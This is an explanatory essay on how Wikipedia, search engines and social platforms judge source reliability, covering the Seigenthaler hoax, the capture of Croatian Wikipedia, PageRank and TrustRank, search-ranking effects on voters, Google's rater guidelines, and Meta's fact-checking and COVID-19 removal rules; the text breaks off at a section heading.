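In May 2005 an anonymous user wrote in the biography of John Seigenthaler, a retired American newspaper editor who had once worked for Robert Kennedy, that people had briefly suspected him of involvement in the murders of both Kennedy brothers. Three days later another editor corrected a spelling mistake but left the accusation in place. It stayed for more than four months, until a friend of Seigenthaler's noticed it, and remained longer on websites that had copied the article.

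Seigenthaler described the episode in *USA Today* that November. American law generally protects a website from liability for what its users post, so he could not realistically sue Wikipedia, and he didn't know who had written the edit. A critic of Wikipedia traced it to a delivery company in Nashville, where a manager admitted writing it as a joke.

Wales responded in December 2005 by stopping unregistered users from creating new articles in the English edition. Editors also wrote a policy that requires them to remove any contentious, poorly sourced claim about a living person without waiting for a discussion. The usual preference for the existing text doesn't apply to these claims, and removing them doesn't count towards the revert limit. Since 2010, administrators have also been able to delete a new biography of a living person after about a week if nobody has supplied a source. On some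 vulnerable pages, most readers don't see a new user's change until an experienced editor has approved it.

Someone could still publish the Seigenthaler sentence on an ordinary page today, though. The policy makes it much easier to remove once somebody notices it, but a less famous person may have no friend who reads the article and notices the error.

### Who ends up in charge

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that local people had managed for generations without a private owner or a government agency in charge. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight features that the ones that lasted tended to share. For instance, users could help change the rules, the people who watched for cheating answered to the users, and penalties started small. In 2007 Viégas and colleagues pointed out that Wikipedia has several of these features.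 Editors write their own rules, anyone can monitor the edit history, and sanctions escalate from a warning to a short block to a permanent ban.

The comparison fits less well on boundaries. Ostrom's fishing communities knew who was entitled to fish, whereas almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and one person can run several accounts. Reading an article, unlike catching a fish, doesn't use it up, but Wikipedia can run short of volunteers' time. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill point out in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) that protecting an encyclopedia can take far more work than attacking it.

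Editors have dealt with many problems by adding rules. Bradi Heaberlin and Simon DeDeo traced fifteen years of Wikipedia's rule pages and reported in 2016 that the principles of the earliest users still dominated. Halfaker and colleagues found in 2013 that the rules had become harder for newer editors to change, and that experienced editors and automated tools were turning away more well-meaning newcomers. The number of active editors in the English edition had been falling since 2007. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill found in 2014 that in most of the 683 other wikis they studied, a small group of early leaders increased its control as the project grew.

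Steinsson's study examines how the winners of early disputes can change what an encyclopedia says. He tracked the opening sections of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, year by year to 2020. He scored them on a five-step scale, from treating a fringe view as normal to debunking it in Wikipedia's own voice. Overall they moved towards debunking, and none moved the other way. The early article on homeopathy reported what its advocates and critics said, but by 2020 the first line called it pseudoscientific.

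He argues that the neutrality policy was vague enough to support both versions, and that one camp won the early disputes. Arbitration rulings on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 mostly sanctioned editors on the fringe side, officially for their behaviour. Others on that side became discouraged and left. Each departure made the next argument harder for those who stayed, because a lone editor quickly reaches the revert limit while several opponents can take turns reverting. On this account, editors were able to deprecate the *Daily Mail* in 2017 because many of the people who used to block such proposals had left.

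Steinsson used the public logs to check what individual editors did after they lost a vote, and found that editors on the fringe side left at a higher rate. But their leaving doesn't show that they were wrong about every source, and other research suggests that Wikipedia may have lost something when they left. Feng Shi and colleagues found in 2019 that politically mixed groups of editors wrote better articles on politics, social issues and science than groups that mostly agreed.

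### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

The Croatian edition has the same core principles as the English one, but nationalists won its early disputes. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators used it to spread far-right accounts of history. Jasenovac was a concentration and extermination camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020, Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac called it a "collection and labor camp". The article also gave deniers' much lower death tolls the same weight as historians' figures.

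Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people to find out why this happened in the Croatian edition but apparently not in the Serbian one, which had a similar number of readers and was just as tempting to nationalists. The Serbian edition's founders had shared power early. Anyone who stayed and edited for a month became an administrator, and after two months could appoint others. In the Croatian edition, one administrator was for a time almost the only active person who could appoint administrators, and newcomers rose mainly through personal ties.

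The Croatian group agreed on its positions in private chats and used fake accounts to rig elections. It also put allies in the role of investigating fake accounts, and one of them later fabricated evidence. An administrator blocked an editor who complained of far-right bias, citing a policy against hate speech. As late as June 2021, the Croatian edition's page on administrators gave no procedure for removing one, and editors had to take complaints about administrators to those same administrators.

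Editors began complaining around 2007. They could appeal to Meta-Wiki, the site where volunteers from all the language editions discuss shared issues, but requests for comment there failed for years. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, reports that one finally led to a ban on the group's leader from every edition in November 2020. Other members of the group lost their powers around the same time, and the editors who replaced them started writing the missing rules.

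The Wikimedia Foundation did not publish an outside expert's report until June 2021. The expert called the failure of the Meta-Wiki route a "significant weakness" and suggested that the Croatian edition explore rejoining the shared Serbo-Croatian one, where editors of different nationalities would have to work together. The Foundation acknowledged that it had not adequately understood the risk of splitting one language community into national editions.

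This explanation rests on two editions and on interviews given after the event, so it can't be conclusive, but it agrees with the finding about mixed groups. One Serbian editor described a community split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers, and another thought the mixture had kept disputes from escalating. Outsiders could also see that something was wrong, because the English, German, French and Spanish editions all described Jasenovac accurately.

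### Congress asks for names

In 2025 Wikipedia's editors also came under pressure from governments. In April Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney in Washington, questioned the Foundation's tax-exempt status and accused it of letting foreign actors spread propaganda. On 27 August two Republican leaders of the US House Oversight Committee asked the Foundation for records of possible manipulation by foreign states and academic institutions since January 2023. They cited the Anti-Defamation League's research on anti-Israel editing and a report that pro-Kremlin networks were altering articles that chatbots learn from. They also asked for names, IP addresses and activity logs for editors whom the Arbitration Committee had acted against. In October Senator Ted Cruz sent a separate letter about left-wing bias.

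The Foundation said it was reviewing the House request and welcomed the chance to answer the committee's questions. It may have had little technical data to hand over, because it normally deletes the IP addresses of registered accounts after 90 days.

Foreign manipulation is a reasonable subject for a legislature to investigate, and the Croatian administrators show how people can misuse anonymity. For similar reasons, Sanger wants the most powerful administrators to give their real names. Gustafson answers that this would undermine intellectual freedom. The House request illustrates her worry, because it sought to identify people whom Wikipedia had already disciplined, and knowing their names would not help correct any article. An editor who thinks a government may learn their name has a good reason to avoid the subject. In 2024, India's Delhi High Court ordered the Foundation to disclose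 details of three editors in a defamation case that a news agency had brought.

### Fewer readers to spot mistakes

Readers find many of Wikipedia's errors and click "edit" to fix them. Someone who reads the same false sentence in a chatbot's answer may never visit the Wikipedia page where they could correct it.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) gives the best estimate of how many readers AI has diverted from Wikipedia. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries placed above the ordinary search results, across the United States, but not yet in Germany or France. The paper compares about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions, before and after that date. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German and 4.82% relative to the French,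 or about 100 million visits a month.

Only about 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, and Google did not show a summary for every search, so the loss on searches that showed one was probably larger. The data stop at the end of 2024, before AI Overviews reached most of Europe. Google disputes how the study measures visits, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

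The Foundation's own figures show a bigger fall. According to the Pew Research Center, the Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier, and attributed the trend to AI. Comparing two years alone can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. Bots viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025.

The Foundation also warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. There is less evidence of this so far. A 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that among popular, recently created articles, those most similar to ChatGPT's output lost more readers than the others after its launch. The evidence that people also edited them less was weaker. Any loss of editors would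 probably do most harm in smaller language editions and on little-read pages, which already have too few people checking them.

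## Search engines: from counting links to rating sources

Google can divert readers from Wikipedia because so many people reach it through a search. A search engine mainly ranks other people's pages, and most users open only the first few. Wikipedia's editors can debate one newspaper for a month, but nobody could do that for billions of web pages, so search engines needed evidence of quality that a computer could collect.

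### Links as votes

In *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual web search engine* (1998, reprinted in 2012), Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, then at Stanford, described a prototype called Google. Engines that relied on matching keywords returned a lot of junk, and some advertisers had learned to mislead them. Brin and Page added PageRank, a score that treats each link to a page as a vote for it. A vote from a high-scoring page counts for more, and a page that links to many others splits its vote between them. On a web of N pages, the score of a page p is:

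score(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × (the sum, over every page q that links to p, of score(q) ÷ the number of links on q)

PageRank models someone who clicks links at random and sometimes gets bored and jumps to any page on the web. The damping factor d is the chance that they follow a link instead of jumping, and a page's score is the share of time they spend there. Brin and Page usually set d to 0.85, a choice that Boldi, Santini and Vigna call "eminently empirical" in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor*.

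In an example web of three pages, A links to B, and both B and C link to A. Nobody links to C, so it gets only the minimum score, 0.15/3 = 0.05. B gets 0.05 plus 0.85 times A's score, and A gets 0.05 plus 0.85 times the combined scores of B and C. The solution is about 0.49 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.05 for C. B has only one incoming link, but it scores almost as high as A because that link comes from A, the highest-scoring page.

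If C's owner creates three dummy pages that link to C, there are six pages in total, and each dummy gets 0.15/6 = 0.025. C's score rises from 0.050 to 0.025 + 0.85 × 0.075, or about 0.089, although its content hasn't changed. A's score falls to about 0.44. *Inside PageRank* (Bianchini, Gori and Scarselli, 2005) describes the method as relying on the "democratic nature of the Web", but anyone can add votes by creating more pages.

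The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proposed a related method in 1999 that gives each page an authority score and a hub score. A page's authority score rises when good hubs link to it, and its hub score rises when it links to good authorities. A librarian's list of cancer charities might be an excellent hub even if it contains no medical information. Both scores depend on links, so people could manipulate them too.

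### From popularity to reliability

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed that, instead of giving every page an equal minimum score as PageRank does, a search engine should give that starting share only to "seed" sites that a person has checked. Trust then spreads from the seeds along links. If A is the only seed in the example, C scores zero however many dummy pages its owner builds, because no trust reaches those pages. The method works as long as good pages seldom link to bad ones.

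Many of the first candidates for seeds were spam. Their owners had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites, partly to look like good hubs. After filtering these out, the researchers examined 1,250 sites and kept 178, each run by a clearly identifiable institution, such as a government body, a university or a company. They then tested the method on 748 sites, nearly all outside the seed set. Almost 20% of those in the second-highest PageRank band were spam, while the top five TrustRank bands contained virtually none. One of the researchers judged both the seeds and the test sites, which the researchers acknowledged as a possible source of bias.

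Spam in this study meant pages built to deceive search engines, not pages that contain false statements. A government statistics office that published an inflated census could easily have qualified as a seed, and it would have passed trust to every site it linked to.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes an attempt at Google to measure the accuracy of websites directly. The software extracts simple facts from web pages, such as a person's nationality. Judging sites by these facts is circular, because a site is accurate if its facts are correct, but the best evidence that a fact is correct may be that accurate sites state it. The software starts with a guess, for example that every site is right 80% of the time, and estimates which facts are true. It then uses those estimates to revise each site's accuracy, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely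 change. It also estimates how often the extraction went wrong, because extraction errors were far more common than factual errors on the pages themselves.

Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored about 119 million pages. The scores had almost no relationship to PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also manually checked 100 sites with high accuracy scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

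This was strong evidence that popularity is a poor substitute for accuracy, at least for facts of this kind. But a site could score well by repeating trivia, such as that the films on a Hindi film site are in Hindi. The method also couldn't detect copying across billions of pages, so it could count copies as independent sources, like the reader who counts ten newspapers that share one agency report. Google presented the method as research and did not announce adding the score to its search engine.

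### What a high rank does to readers

Readers often treat a page's position as a sign of its quality. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment at Cornell University in which researchers tracked students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten questions. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. Of the 22 students, 16 produced usable data, and none suspected any manipulation.

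Separate judges rated how promising each result looked. In the normal order, students who clicked only one of the top two results chose the first in 19 cases out of 20 when it was the better one, and in five out of seven when it was the worse one. Seven cases are very few, but the swapped group showed a similar pattern, choosing the top result in 10 cases out of 17 when it was the worse one. Bing Pan, a member of the team, led a fuller analysis in 2007 and concluded that the students trusted Google's ranking more than their own judgement.

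Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany in 2016. Position still had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance now had more influence on what they clicked. When the researchers reversed the order, about half of first clicks went to Google's best result, now at the bottom of the page. Most of the students were taking library and information courses, so they may have been unusually good at searching.

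People can click a link without believing the page. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, came closer to measuring belief by asking people which political candidate they preferred before and after using an imitation search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, but some saw pages favouring one candidate first, and others saw pages favouring the opponent first. They report that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more.

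The computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that Epstein and Robertson calculated the shift by combining the gains of two candidates, when anyone using a search engine to influence an election would favour only one. In one early test, Americans chose between two Australian politicians they barely knew. Support for candidate A rose from 8 to 22 in the group of 34 that saw A's pages first, but support for candidate B rose only from 23 to 24 in the group of 34 that saw B's pages first. Epstein and Robertson added the two gains, 14 and 1, and divided by the 31 people who had initially supported the candidate their group's results favoured, which gives 48%.

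Their most realistic experiment involved 2,150 people in India shortly before a real election. Zweig calculates in *Watching the watchers* that the rankings won over 2 to 4% of each group, which could still decide a close race. The 20% figure leaves out people who moved away from the favoured candidate. The 80% figure that Epstein has often repeated comes from one of many demographic subgroups the researchers tested.

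The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung were surprised that the results were so consistent, with all 60 comparisons going in the predicted direction. But they argue in The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015) that the rankings were far more slanted than real ones, and that participants questioned before and after searching may feel they are supposed to change their minds. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress that the company had found the methodology flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019). The experiments show what a biased ranking might do, but they don't provide evidence that Google's ranking is biased.

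*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) found similar effects outside elections. The study recruited 1,137 Americans without strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of homosexuality. Two-thirds saw biased results and the rest saw a mixed list. The reported shifts in the biased groups were 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%. The percentages also make the shifts look larger than they were. In the first experiment, the number of people who held the favoured view rose by 25%, from 124 to 155. That is 31 more people, or about 13% of the 246 who saw biased results.

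Starting in 2019, Kevin Aslett and colleagues asked people to judge recent news articles. They reported in *Nature* that people who searched online to check a false article became more likely to believe it, by about 19% in one experiment. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned unreliable pages. Advice to look something up can therefore backfire when there is little good material to find.

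### Data voids and wrong answers

In 2018, Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing search engine, and the researcher danah boyd used the term "data voids" for search queries for which little reliable material exists. A search engine still returns results for these queries, and the best match may be a page that someone wrote to fill the gap. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before a gunman killed 26 people at a church there in November 2017, so for the first hours afterwards, false stories about the killer's politics had little competition in search results.

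A void can also form around a particular wording. In December 2016 *The Observer* reported that the first Google result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page of denial on the neo-Nazi site Stormfront. Reliable history was plentiful, but deniers' pages matched the question better because they were mostly about whether the Holocaust happened, which historians seldom write about.

Featured snippets made mistakes like this more serious. A featured snippet is an extract from one web page that Google displays above the ordinary results as an answer. When someone asked a Google Home speaker in early 2017 whether Barack Obama was planning a coup, it read out a snippet containing a conspiracy theory. The listener heard no competing result and couldn't easily tell where the answer came from.

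A search engine can take a wrong answer from a reliable source. In 2021 a Google snippet on what to do when someone has a seizure included holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The University of Utah's health service had listed these as things not to do, and Google's software had dropped the "not". Dong and colleagues distinguished errors on a page from errors in extracting its contents. This was an extraction error, so a rating of the source would not have caught it.

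In 2022 Google said it had begun checking whether its snippets agreed with other high-quality pages. It also said it was showing 40% fewer snippets for questions with a false premise, such as "When did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln?" Agreement helps most when the other pages are independent, but Google did not say it checked for this. Google's newer AI Overviews combine several pages instead of quoting one.

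In April 2017 Ben Gomes, then a vice-president of engineering at Google, wrote that about 0.25% of daily queries were returning offensive or clearly misleading content that people had not been looking for. Google's broader response was to adjust its ranking to favour more "authoritative" pages and demote low-quality ones. In 2019 the company added that during a developing crisis its systems put authority ahead of how recent a page is or how exactly it matches the words of a query.

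That protects readers from whoever publishes first, and it would have helped in Sutherland Springs. It works less well if the official account is wrong and the correction comes from a small website.

### The raters and their handbook

Google relies partly on about 16,000 outside contractors, called search quality raters, to decide what counts as authoritative. They assess pages and sets of search results using a public handbook of more than 180 pages. Its main test is E-E-A-T, which stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Experience, which Google added in December 2022, means first-hand knowledge of the subject. Expertise means knowledge or skill, and authoritativeness means being a source that people commonly turn to. Trust covers whether the page is accurate, honest and safe, and it outweighs the others. The handbook gives the example of a financial scam, which is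 untrustworthy even if the scammer is highly experienced.

Raters apply a stricter standard to topics that the handbook calls "Your Money or Your Life", which could seriously affect someone's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. A patient's description of chemotherapy can rate highly for experience, but advice on the dose needs medical expertise and should agree with established expert consensus. A September 2025 revision gave government and civic topics their own category, which covers voting information and subjects that could affect trust in public institutions. But an institution may have lost trust for good reasons, and the page that explains those reasons may come from a little-known author.

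The handbook tells raters to look for news articles, expert recommendations, awards and Wikipedia pages about a website, and not to rely only on what the site claims about itself. This method resembles Goldman's third-party appraisals. Like Wikipedia's source ratings, it favours sites that established publications already respect.

Google uses ratings to test proposed changes to its ranking system. If raters prefer the results that a new version produces, that counts in favour of launching it. No individual rating directly changes a page's position, so a vitamin seller's page doesn't drop when a rater gives it the lowest score. But launching a new version may push the page down, along with thousands of similar sites.

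Ratings also affect ranking in a way that Google's public explanations emphasised less. In the US government's antitrust case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found in September 2025 that the company trained a ranking model called RankEmbed on two main kinds of data, users' search logs and raters' scores. A model trained this way can learn which features raters tend to mark down and apply that to pages no rater has seen. Ratings therefore affect a page's position, even though they don't directly determine it.

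### What a demoted site can find out

If a site loses its place in Google's results because a Google employee penalised it for breaking the spam rules, Google notifies the owner through its Search Console service, and the owner can fix the problem and ask for a review. If the automatic ranking demotes the site, the owner gets no notice or individual explanation and cannot appeal. Google generally advises these owners to improve the content and wait, sometimes for months, until a later update.

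The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, said its traffic from Google fell by 67% in the three months after the April 2017 change. It accused Google of political censorship, which Google denied. The site could not find out whether Google had judged it unreliable, changed how it matched certain queries or made a mistake. The *Daily Mail*, by contrast, could read every argument that Wikipedia's editors had made against it.

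*The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, from Epstein's research group, states that people whose content a company suppresses generally have no recourse, even in the courts. That is close to true in the United States. Search King, an Oklahoma company that sold advertising on sites with high PageRanks, sued Google for lowering Search King's score. Brin and Page had called PageRank "an objective measure" of a page's citation importance, but in 2003 a federal judge dismissed the case because a PageRank was an opinion protected by the First Amendment, even if Google had lowered it deliberately.

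European law offers more, but it works slowly. Foundem, a British price-comparison site, largely disappeared from Google's results in 2006 and complained to the European Commission in 2009. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Since 2020, EU rules have required search engines to publish the main factors that determine their rankings, but search engines don't have to explain why a particular site fell, and they can withhold details that would help people manipulate the results.

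Search companies have a good reason for some secrecy, since C's owner could exploit PageRank only by knowing how it worked. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what a company says about its ranking. In 1998 Brin and Page themselves complained that commercial secrecy had left search technology "largely a black art".

Most of what outsiders know about Google's ranking comes from a leak and from evidence the company had to produce in court. Google's staff had publicly played down the role of clicks for years, but in 2023 the executive Pandu Nayak testified that a system called Navboost used 13 months of users' clicks. If people click the top result partly because it is at the top, a system that simply counts clicks will help keep it there. Joachims and colleagues showed how to reduce this problem by recording when someone skips a higher result to click a lower one, since that choice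 goes against the ranking.

Internal Google documentation leaked in 2024 described more than 14,000 items of data, including one named "siteAuthority", although Google had long denied having an overall authority score for websites. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned that they might be outdated or out of context, and they did not show how much each item counted. Government notes of a February 2025 interview with a Google engineer, later an exhibit in the antitrust case, describe a quality score that depends largely on the site and changes little from one query to another. One input is PageRank, which the notes describe as a measure of distance from a known good source, though they do not list the good sources. This measure is much closer to TrustRank than to the original PageRank, which counted links as votes.

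Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The evidence included a 2020 study in which Google found that it could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue, so dissatisfied users were a weak check on the company. Mehta's remedy requires Google to share some of its data with competitors. This may eventually give people better alternatives, but the remedy doesn't give a demoted site the right to an explanation. Google appealed in January 2026.

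Regulators in Europe have paid more attention to the sites being ranked. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers under a policy against hosting other companies' commercial content. In January 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to rank businesses fairly and give them an effective way to complain. A reader who finds a false page at the top of the results, by contrast, can do little more than send feedback.

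## Platforms defer to official bodies and add appeals

A search engine can rank a false page lower, but a social network also has to decide what to do about posts that its own users write and share. Facebook did not want to judge those posts itself. Five weeks after an American presidential election in which invented news stories had spread widely on the site, Mosseri (2016) wrote for the company in *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* that it could not "become arbiters of truth". Facebook turned to outside fact-checkers instead.

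### Facebook's outside fact-checkers

At first, if enough readers reported a story as fake, Facebook passed it to five organisations, including the Associated Press and Snopes. All five belonged to the International Fact-Checking Network, run by the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school. If a story failed the check, Facebook left it online but marked it as "disputed" and showed it lower in people's feeds. By 2022 the company, now called Meta, had more than 80 partner organisations working in over 60 languages (Meta, 2022).

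Suppose someone posted that a skin cream prevents flu. In the later version of the programme, software flagged the post as likely misinformation and added it to a queue, with fast-spreading posts near the front. Fact-checkers chose posts from the queue or found their own. PolitiFact, one of the original partners, says it checks claims against primary sources, public data and interviews. The fact-checker rated the post "false", "altered", "partly false" or "missing context" and wrote an article explaining why. Meta put the rating and a link to the article on the post, and hid "false" and "altered" posts behind a warning screen that users had to click through.

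Meta also lowered the post's ranking score, but a post from a group that someone visited often could still stay near the top of that person's feed. Software searched for copies of the post, so one article could lead to warnings on thousands of posts. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020) reports that about 4,000 articles led to warnings on about 40 million posts in March 2020.

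The fact-checkers chose the ratings, the Network assessed the fact-checkers, and Meta decided how each rating affected a post. In its 2023 opinion *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta created to review its decisions, described several gaps in this arrangement. Ordinary users could not appeal against a label in the app and had to email the fact-checker. Meta did not let fact-checkers rate politicians' posts. The fact-checkers never reached the overwhelming majority of posts in the queue. Meta told the Board that most of those posts were not false, but offered no evidence.

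### What the labels did

Experiments suggest that specific warnings work even on people who distrust their source. Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments with about 14,000 Americans and reported in 2024 that warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

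Labelling only some false stories can make people more willing to share the others. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that people who saw no labels were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. When the researchers labelled some of the false headlines, people were willing to share 16.1% of the labelled ones and 36.2% of the unlabelled ones. Some readers apparently assumed that a headline without a warning had passed a check. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked true headlines as true. Facebook had no such mark, and most of the posts in its queue were never checked.

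General reminders had much less effect. During the pandemic, Meta put labels linking to official information on any post that its software classified as being about COVID-19, whether or not the post was true. It then ran an experiment in which one group of users kept seeing all the labels, two groups saw them less often and one saw none. The amount of COVID-19 misinformation did not differ significantly between the groups, and Meta dropped the labels.

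Rosen reported in 2020 that when people saw a fact-checker's warning, 95% of the time they did not go on to view the post. Meta's figures to the Oversight Board for late 2022 showed that about 10% of Facebook users uncovered posts behind a warning screen, compared with 43% of Instagram users. Someone who leaves a post covered may still believe the claim if a friend repeats it.

### Why Meta ended the programme in the United States

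On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would drop its American fact-checkers. He said they had been "too politically biased" and had "destroyed more trust than they've created" (Daily Tribune, 2025). He planned to replace them with Community Notes, which users write and rate.

Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and helped found the Network, replied that Meta knew its partners had signed a code requiring them to be transparent and nonpartisan. OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025) adds that some of these organisations relied heavily on Meta's payments to survive. Meta could therefore stop much of their work by ending a contract, whether or not their ratings were accurate.

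An even-handed rule can penalise one side more, so counting the labels each party's supporters received would not show whether the labelling was biased. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues found a similar imbalance on Twitter, where accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag during the 2020 election were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump accounts had also shared more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the quality. Fact-checkers could still introduce bias when choosing which claims to check, since each organisation used its own editorial standards for that.

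### The pandemic rule

Posts rated by fact-checkers stayed online, but during the COVID-19 pandemic platforms removed posts that contradicted health authorities. On 28 January 2020, Meta adopted a policy of removing claims during a public health emergency if health authorities said they were false and could directly contribute to imminent physical harm. It relied mainly on the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By 2022, its list of claims to remove had grown to 80, including the claim that 5G phone masts spread the virus.

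Meta's staff generally picked out the claims and asked an authority about them. They once asked whether COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks and whether the claim could lead people to refuse a vaccine. The authority answered that there was no evidence that they do, and that unfounded fear of heart attacks could discourage people from getting vaccinated. It also mentioned reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination. A doctor could distinguish the heart attack claim from the myocarditis reports, but software looking for posts about vaccines and hearts might not. Meta's rules did allow questions, jokes, political opinions and personal experiences.

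YouTube had a simpler rule, which banned misinformation that "contradicts medical information about COVID-19" from the WHO or local health authorities. In April 2020, its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, told CNN that anything against the WHO's recommendations would break the rules, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus*. That October, YouTube extended the ban to claims about vaccines.

The wording left unclear which authority to follow when the two disagreed. They had already disagreed in April 2020, when the CDC began advising the public to wear cloth masks, which the WHO did not recommend for general use until June. In December 2024 YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* still named both. By July 2026 YouTube had retired its last separate COVID-19 rules and named only the local health authority, warning that its policies may lag behind new guidance. The change makes clear which body takes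 priority, but it also ties the rule more closely to each country's government.

### "NOT airborne"

The WHO's statements on how the virus spreads were an early test of this kind of rule. At a press conference on 11 February 2020, its director-general said the virus was airborne, then corrected himself. On 28 March the WHO tweeted a "fact check" stating "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a study of infection control science in the pandemic, links the message to a global shortage of protective equipment, which the WHO thought officials in some countries were overusing.

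The distinction affected what people should do. If the virus spread mainly in large droplets that soon fell to the ground, keeping apart and washing hands would help a great deal. If it also spread in tiny particles that could float for hours, people indoors needed fresh air and well-fitting masks, even when they stood far apart.

There was already evidence for airborne spread in March 2020. Eleven days before the WHO's post, a laboratory study had reported that the virus could survive in floating particles for at least three hours. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) points out that many scientists thought airborne spread likely and that the WHO called the idea misinformation. According to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, 239 scientists sent the WHO an open letter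 in July, and the WHO replied that the evidence was unconvincing.

By March 2020 nobody had proved that airborne spread was a major route, and the WHO's mistake was to present this open question as settled. Later research showed that the route was important, and the WHO changed its position gradually. It began promoting ventilation in November 2020, accepted in April 2021 that small floating particles mattered, and plainly used the word "airborne" on one of its web pages that December. The CDC posted an acknowledgment of airborne spread in September 2020, removed it three days later, and acknowledged airborne spread again in May 2021.

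An engineer who made a video in April 2020 about how the virus might drift across a room would have broken Wojcicki's version of the rule. It is unclear whether YouTube removed any such video. By June 2022, Meta's list included the claim that COVID-19 cannot spread through the air, so Meta could have removed a post that repeated the WHO's own message from 2020.

### The "man-made" virus

On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health organisations, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It dropped the ban on 26 May.

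Facebook's ban covered the claim that Covid-19 was man-made, which is narrower than the claim that it came from a laboratory, because a laboratory could also have released a natural virus by accident. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) described the ban as covering posts that suggested the virus came from a laboratory. A moderator with a few seconds for each post could have confused the two claims as well.

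When Facebook imposed the ban, most virologists who had written on the subject thought deliberate engineering very unlikely. The day after the announcement, a WHO mission to Wuhan, China, also called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". But the WHO's director-general said in March that the accident theory needed more investigation, and in May 18 scientists made a similar appeal in the journal *Science*. Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) reports that Facebook lifted the ban as President Biden ordered his own inquiry. Facebook cited the continuing investigations and no new finding about the virus.

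Later inquiries did not show that the banned claim was true. Most American intelligence agencies judged in August 2021, with low confidence, that nobody had genetically engineered the virus, but they disagreed about whether it had come from an animal or a laboratory accident. In 2025 a WHO advisory group said the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data China had not shared. Even if the claim turns out to be false, Facebook was wrong to ban it when too little was known.

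The ban also did not fit well with Meta's own test of imminent physical harm. Believing that masks are useless could lead someone to catch the virus within days, but it is much harder to see how a belief about its origin could do the same. One group told the Oversight Board that people were blaming Asian Americans for the virus. That is a serious harm, but rules against hate speech and harassment address it more directly.

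### Could a platform have judged for itself?

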